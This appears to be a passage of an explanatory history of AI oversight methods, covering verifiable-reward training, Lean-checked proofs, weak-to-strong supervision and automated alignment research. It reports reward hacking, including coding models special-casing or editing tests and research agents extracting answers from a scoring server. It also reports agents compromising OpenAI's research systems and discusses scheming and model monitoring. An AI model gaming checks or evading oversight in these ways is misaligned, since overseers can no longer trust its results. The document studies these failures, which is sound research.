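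Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One independent critique may therefore be almost as good as a full debate for labeling answers, and it costs less. Used this way, the method resembles the critique models that OpenAI had been building since 2022. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, because debaters could learn to exploit a judge who never hears a reply.

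Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on their improved labels. They needed to know when the judge was wrong, so they chose tasks that a program could grade and left fuzzy tasks, such as designing experiments, for later work. The gap in ability between judge and model will also grow. Elasky and colleagues summarize a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which Engels and colleagues found that debate succeeded most often at a given gap, but that success rates fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

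## Training on answers that a machine can check

On tasks that a program can grade, like those Elasky and colleagues used, the program can supply the reward instead of a judge. It may compare an answer with a known one, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. From late 2024, developers moved much of the training of leading models to this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links the strong results of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding to the ability of programs to check answers in those fields.

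### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a model that had only learned to predict text, without showing it any human-written examples of how to reason. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format.

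For a math problem, accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For a programming problem, software ran the model's code on a set of test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The reward did not restrict how the model reasoned.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared them with one another. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

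A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. The average accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but not so hard that it always does.

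On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning also got longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues thought the original model already had much of this potential because its training text included a lot of mathematics and code.

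The KL penalty constrained R1-Zero much less than it constrains models in ordinary RLHF. Its weight was only 0.001, and the engineers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could drift far from its starting point. Such drift would be risky with a learned reward model, but a program that compares the model's final number with the correct one works equally well however strange the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models on these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training.

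### Where people enter the process

| Step | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Mostly customers' requests | Questions with a reference answer or tests |
| Defining a good answer | Researchers write instructions and labelers interpret them | Engineers supply the answers, the tests and the rules for matching |
| Judging answers | Labelers rank a sample, and a reward model predicts their rankings | A program checks every answer |
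| Keeping up with a changing model | People may need to label its newer answers | The same check still applies |

People did their judging for R1-Zero before training began. They didn't need to be better at mathematics than the finished model or follow its reasoning, as long as the reference answers were right.

Training for the second model, R1, involved people again because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. Later stages added examples of tasks such as writing and translation, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

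| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Training on checkable rewards had produced a model that reasoned well but was a poor assistant. The extra stages barely changed its mathematics score but more than tripled its score on open-ended requests.

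### A proof that nobody has to follow

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because they were hard to check. A proof can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument, so matching its last line isn't enough to verify it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes research-level proofs as similarly hard to confirm without expert review.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem. In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. The dishonest debater who split the possible factors of a number into 1,000 ranges would fail, because the proof would have to cover every range.

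In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how waves focus and implies that extreme focusing can't last long. Mathematicians didn't prove it in two dimensions until 2019. The models proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day.

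Understanding the proof takes longer. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called this manuscript and two others "raw research data," and said the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of the results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes such work on another of OpenAI's October proofs, which rules out a troublesome kind of exception in the theory of prime numbers. Mathematicians spent weeks finding simpler versions, often with AI help, and one is only three pages long. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, said he generally doesn't read AI papers directly, but asks an AI for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself.

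Nobody has to wait for those weeks of study just to decide whether to reward a proof. This is the clearest success so far for the idea that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. It depends on a special feature of mathematics, that people have agreed on exact rules for what counts as a proof.

### Checking the question

Lean can't check whether a theorem states what people meant. For example, someone formalizing the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, might write "for every N, there are primes p and q larger than N, and q − p is at most 2," but forget to require that q be larger than p. Then p and q can be the same prime, and the statement follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, even though it doesn't show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

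A model may make this translation itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) says that a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. If training rewarded a model for every theorem whose proof Lean accepted and also let it write the theorems, it could get more reward by making them easier. Someone other than the model therefore has to choose the theorem statements, or at least read them.

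Reading the formal statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes this point about the August results, whose manuscripts fill 249 pages. In early October, OpenAI released papers on another 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss one of the proofs, which is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and takes 199 pages. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, and they saw little room for a mistake in that statement. But only 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

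People also have to notice how much of a paper the formal proof covers. In December, OpenAI published a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the theorem Lean accepted covers one such space, while the accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily assume it covered both claims.

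### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Tests for ordinary software are much weaker than proofs because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, then tests it on three examples. The model could write a program that recognizes those three lists, returns the right answers and fails on everything else. Coding models have cheated this way, and they have also changed the tests when they could edit the project's files.

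This is almost the same as the old specification problem. The engineer wants a program that works on every list, but the reward depends on only three of them. Soares's explanation of why a maximizer would build animatronic dolls applies here too, since programs that pass the tests usually work, until something optimizes hard for passing. Engineers can hide the tests, prevent the model from editing them and add more, but each measure closes only the loopholes somebody has thought of.

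Training is most likely to teach a model to cheat on problems it rarely solves. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, a model finds 1 real solution and 10 tricks that pass the tests. Ten of the 11 rewarded attempts are tricks, so training mostly teaches it to cheat. On an easy problem with 500 real solutions and the same 10 tricks, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are tricks. Stronger models will solve more problems honestly, but they may also find tricks that weaker ones couldn't, and engineers will give them harder problems.

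Good tests can take a lot of care to build. DeepSeek had 7,655 programming contest problems whose original tests weren't public, so it had a language model write programs to generate new ones. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. This is a sensible way to catch the errors contestants make when trying to solve a problem, but it gives less protection against a model that is rewarded for finding whatever the tests miss.

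When a model exploits a gap in the automatic check, people can often find out by reading the code, but this again depends on how well they can judge it. The misleading programs in the disputed study by Wen and colleagues came from a model trained with this kind of automatic reward.

### Rubrics

Many tasks have no test at all. Yang and colleagues give the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work by agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and quality depends on context. Developers increasingly use rubrics for these tasks. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model uses to score each answer. (A constitution does something similar for a model's conduct in general.)

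For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language, and take away 4 for an invented drug dosage. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language scores 6, or 2 if it also invents a dosage. Each item is easier to judge than the answer's overall quality, and the doctor writes the list once instead of reading thousands of answers. But as with Sparrow's 23 rules, an answer can satisfy the whole list and still include dangerous advice that the doctor didn't think to penalize.

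DeepSeek used a simple version for R1, with one set of criteria for all general requests. A language model first wrote its own answer to a request, then compared two other answers for errors, helpfulness, relevance, concision and missing information. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, to reduce preference for whichever came first. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure winning and losing answers were about equally long across the dataset. They trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

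During the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, which included this reward, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests. Language models also grade both tests, and DeepSeek had taken the format of its judging instructions from Arena-Hard. Part of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning what those instructions reward, which is the problem Ziegler and colleagues warned about in 2019. R1 also tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's human votes after an adjustment for style, which is some independent evidence that people liked the result.

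When the team trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward also failed: its scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. Careful criteria, repeated judgments and matched lengths did not prevent this, so the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward.

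### Which tasks still need judges

When a machine check captures nearly everything people want, training is no longer limited by what human judges can evaluate. People can then train a model to solve problems they couldn't solve themselves, because the check rejects mistakes they couldn't find. Assisted judges and debates had only come close to this, and mathematical work in 2026 shows that it works on problems well beyond those in contests.

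Tasks that a machine can't check are still subject to the limits of human judges. A check also has to be fast enough to use during training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. In one test, R1 fixed 49.2% of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. On AIME problems, where checking is almost instant, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

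Alignment experiments can take days, and someone must judge whether they measured the right thing. Lean now makes it practical to supervise the kind of theorem-proving system that Leike suggested in 2022, but nobody can yet write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem for Lean to check. Checkable rewards have therefore mainly narrowed the range of tasks that depend on judges. They may also make the remaining judging harder, because a model that becomes much more capable by training on mathematics and code can use those abilities in work that people still have to evaluate.

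## Weak supervisors and automated alignment researchers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's 2022 plan depended on building AI that could do alignment research, most of which no program can check. In July 2023 the company gave a new team, called Superalignment, four years to build it. The team closed after ten months, but by then it had devised an experiment in which a weak model supervises a strong one. In 2026 Anthropic set copies of Claude to work on the same problem. The copies far outscored two human researchers, but they also tried to cheat.

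### The Superalignment team

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced an OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, a system roughly as good at alignment research as people are. OpenAI planned to then run this system on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. The company said RLHF would not be enough to align superintelligence.

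The team's plan kept assisted judging but added work on generalization, or how a model behaves on tasks nobody supervised. It also included automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model, two areas OpenAI had admitted neglecting in 2022. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could detect them.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI reassigned the about 25 people who remained. The company said it was integrating the work into its other research teams, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

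About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI had not explained how to calculate the share, and one person said it could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development.

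In 2022 Leike had argued that OpenAI could move computing power to alignment whenever its techniques fell short. If these accounts are right, the company didn't do so even after promising it in public. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he kept working toward an automated alignment researcher.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In December 2023 the team published its best-known experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a judge can train a model that ends up better at the task than the judge. Nobody had a broadly superhuman model to try this on, so they used a small model as the judge and a larger one as the student:

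1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best score it could be expected to reach.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score).

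If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy the mistakes, so it would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels would outperform that supervisor, because the model may already be able to do the task and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Similarly, someone fluent in French who sees a beginner's corrections can work out that the exercise is about grammar, then find errors the beginner missed.

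The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8, even with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
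| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher after the student practiced predicting the text of the replies |

The improvement on language tasks came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. In effect, the student trained toward

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 60% chance of being true, the student classifies it as false, and α is 0.5. The target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the student keeps answering "false." This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it also makes the student's confident errors harder to correct.

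The poor result on ChatGPT replies matters most for alignment because RLHF relies on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, a PGR of 0.1 would bring the student to only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues didn't know why the results were so much worse on this task than on the others. They concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

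The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but this result may not carry over to human supervisors. The students had never studied how small models go wrong, whereas every language model has read an enormous amount of human writing. A superhuman model might therefore find human errors easy to predict and say what people would believe, like the "human simulator" in the vault thought experiment. The experiment may also have been too easy because the students' training text probably contained good human answers to similar questions, while no text contains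 superhuman answers.

### Nine copies of Claude

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, describes how Anthropic gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models had to identify which of two chat replies people had preferred, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst.

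Each copy had its own workspace and could share results with the others on a forum and submit predictions to a server for scoring. The researchers suggested a different, deliberately vague direction to each copy, such as using interpretability tools, then let it choose ideas and run experiments.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison wasn't equal, because the agents had more hours than two people could work in a week and were free to invent methods. Still, the result shows that money can now buy a lot of progress on a problem like this one.

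One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how far to trust each label. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and on examples like this one it is right 70% of the time. The untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Combining the two gives odds of

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58,

or a 37% chance that A is better, so the method leans toward B despite the label. It trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeats.

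Leaving the agents alone worked better than managing them closely. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running a small test of an idea. But agents without separate starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress.

### Cheating, and whether the methods transferred

The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. On a coding version, where the student had to predict whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead.

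Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could change a single prediction, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up. With 1,000 test questions, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the answer.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones as the researchers blocked the old ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected the cheating and disqualified the entries. Honest entries could still benefit from luck, because agents could submit without limit and keep their best score. Results on other data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

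On those, the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had failed to draw out Sonnet 4's existing knowledge. They also warned that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data. In its announcement, Anthropic called the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identified it as the one that scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tried at that scale.

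Anthropic had chosen a problem unusually suited to automation, with one objective score. It said the results didn't mean its models were general-purpose alignment scientists. Wen and colleagues thought the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

### Repairing a stronger model

In August 2026, Anthropic had automated researchers work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public tests, and the best ones also helped on unseen tests and larger models. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The human researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their proposals, so Anthropic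 didn't treat this as a direct comparison.

Another trial came closer to the purpose of an automated alignment researcher. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,000 training examples. By these measures, the weaker model nearly matched the company's own procedure. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

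The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and it flagged attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic thought Opus had probably caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning, but warned that later models might not reveal it.

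### How much research agents finish unaided

OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, including alignment. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built an automated "research intern," meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline it had set for the Superalignment team.

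OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of how often its agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the increase may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about,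 but said agents had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably in large part because of help from AI. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

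These figures are strong evidence that AI can do much of the work of research, but weaker evidence about alignment, because completing an assigned task doesn't show that it was the right task or that anyone drew the right conclusion from the result.

### Leike's optimism in 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. Early in 2025 he had worried that large amounts of reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, and several models of that period did lie or cheat on tests. Later that year the trend reversed. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third grades the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 behaved much better than those from May, and OpenAI's and Google's had also improved.

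He called the measure very imperfect, and later events support his caution, since better average behavior in audits did not rule out serious failures in use. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

The lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks came even though Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels didn't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that rely on it didn't help.

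He didn't think this would necessarily stop automated alignment research, because researchers had made several parts of it measurable. For example, PGR measures progress on weak supervision, and auditing measures the behavior of finished models. In other areas, people could write a rubric and revise it whenever agents found a way to game it. Poor judgment about which ideas to pursue might matter less if agents could try many, discard most, and repeat the promising experiments several times.

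Leike's last argument was that if a system were only as good as human researchers, the researchers judging its work could read and understand it, since alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have solved the alignment of superintelligence, such a system could too.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, challenged that argument in May in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had helped invent debate. They argued that even if the agents aren't secretly sabotaging the research, it could still lead people to trust a dangerous model.

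They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. It is much harder to decide what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one, and nobody can safely check the answer by releasing the new model to see whether it does serious harm. Physicists accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether," until experiments and a better theory changed their minds, but alignment researchers might not have that long to correct a mistake.

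People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of trained agents to be harder to find, because training for reviewers' approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others. If a body of research contains 80 visible mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, they catch 74 and miss 26. If training then eliminates 90% of the visible mistakes and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch about 9 and miss about 19. Reviewers who counted only the mistakes they caught would think the research had become eight times more reliable, but the number they missed would have fallen by only about a quarter.

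Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py," which reveals the test to the model being tested. And agents may produce so much research that people have to review it quickly.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Ten studies look for scheming, each with a 50% chance of detecting it if it is there, and none finds any. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and none could detect scheming if it is false. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%. A reviewer who found no error in any of the ten papers could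 still be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

Agents that share training and data are more likely to share such assumptions. In a mild example from Anthropic's own experiments, agents without assigned directions soon pursued similar ideas. Existing forms of debate and recursive reward modeling may not help, because they break a question into parts but have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

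### Models watching models

In March 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, took a position between these two in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He thought AI had arguably already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep it safe. Yet alignment had kept improving, which he called perhaps the most important good news in the field. His reason was that models showed little sign of scheming or of colluding with each other, so they could monitor other models.

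Barak warned that if that changed, people would struggle even to measure how aligned a model is. He also rejected the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. In his view, alignment needs many rounds of experiments, not one clever idea that an automated researcher might find, and meanwhile companies will keep using AI where mistakes do more harm.

### What the optimists and critics disagree about

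Leike, Barak and the British researchers all expect AI to do much of the alignment research, and none of them thinks anyone has solved how to supervise hard fuzzy tasks. They disagree mainly about whether people who can understand a piece of alignment research can also tell whether it is right.

Leike's plan requires people to be able to follow the agents' work, at least while the agents are no better than human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that following every step is not enough. Anyone can understand an experiment in which a model answers 1,000 questions honestly, but deciding whether the same model would be honest when lying would help it achieve a goal and nobody could check requires a different kind of judgment.

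This also explains why they value measurements differently. Leike thinks a good score turns part of a fuzzy problem into one that agents can work on. His critics answer that someone still has to decide whether the score tracks what people care about, and that this decision is the fuzzy part. The April experiment partly supports both views. The researchers understood the agents' methods and checked them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They also caught the cheating, although they hadn't foreseen it. But they could compare the results with correct labels, and nobody has such labels for whether a future model is safe.

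They also disagree about whether people could correct a mistake in time. Leike expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements, so people could adjust their safeguards along the way. Bowkis and colleagues fear that one overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. Small improvements help only if people can find each generation's faults before it helps approve the next.

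Some of this can be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another group, also with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents records of real projects that ended after the agents' training cutoff, so that researchers can compare the agents' judgments with what turned out to be true.
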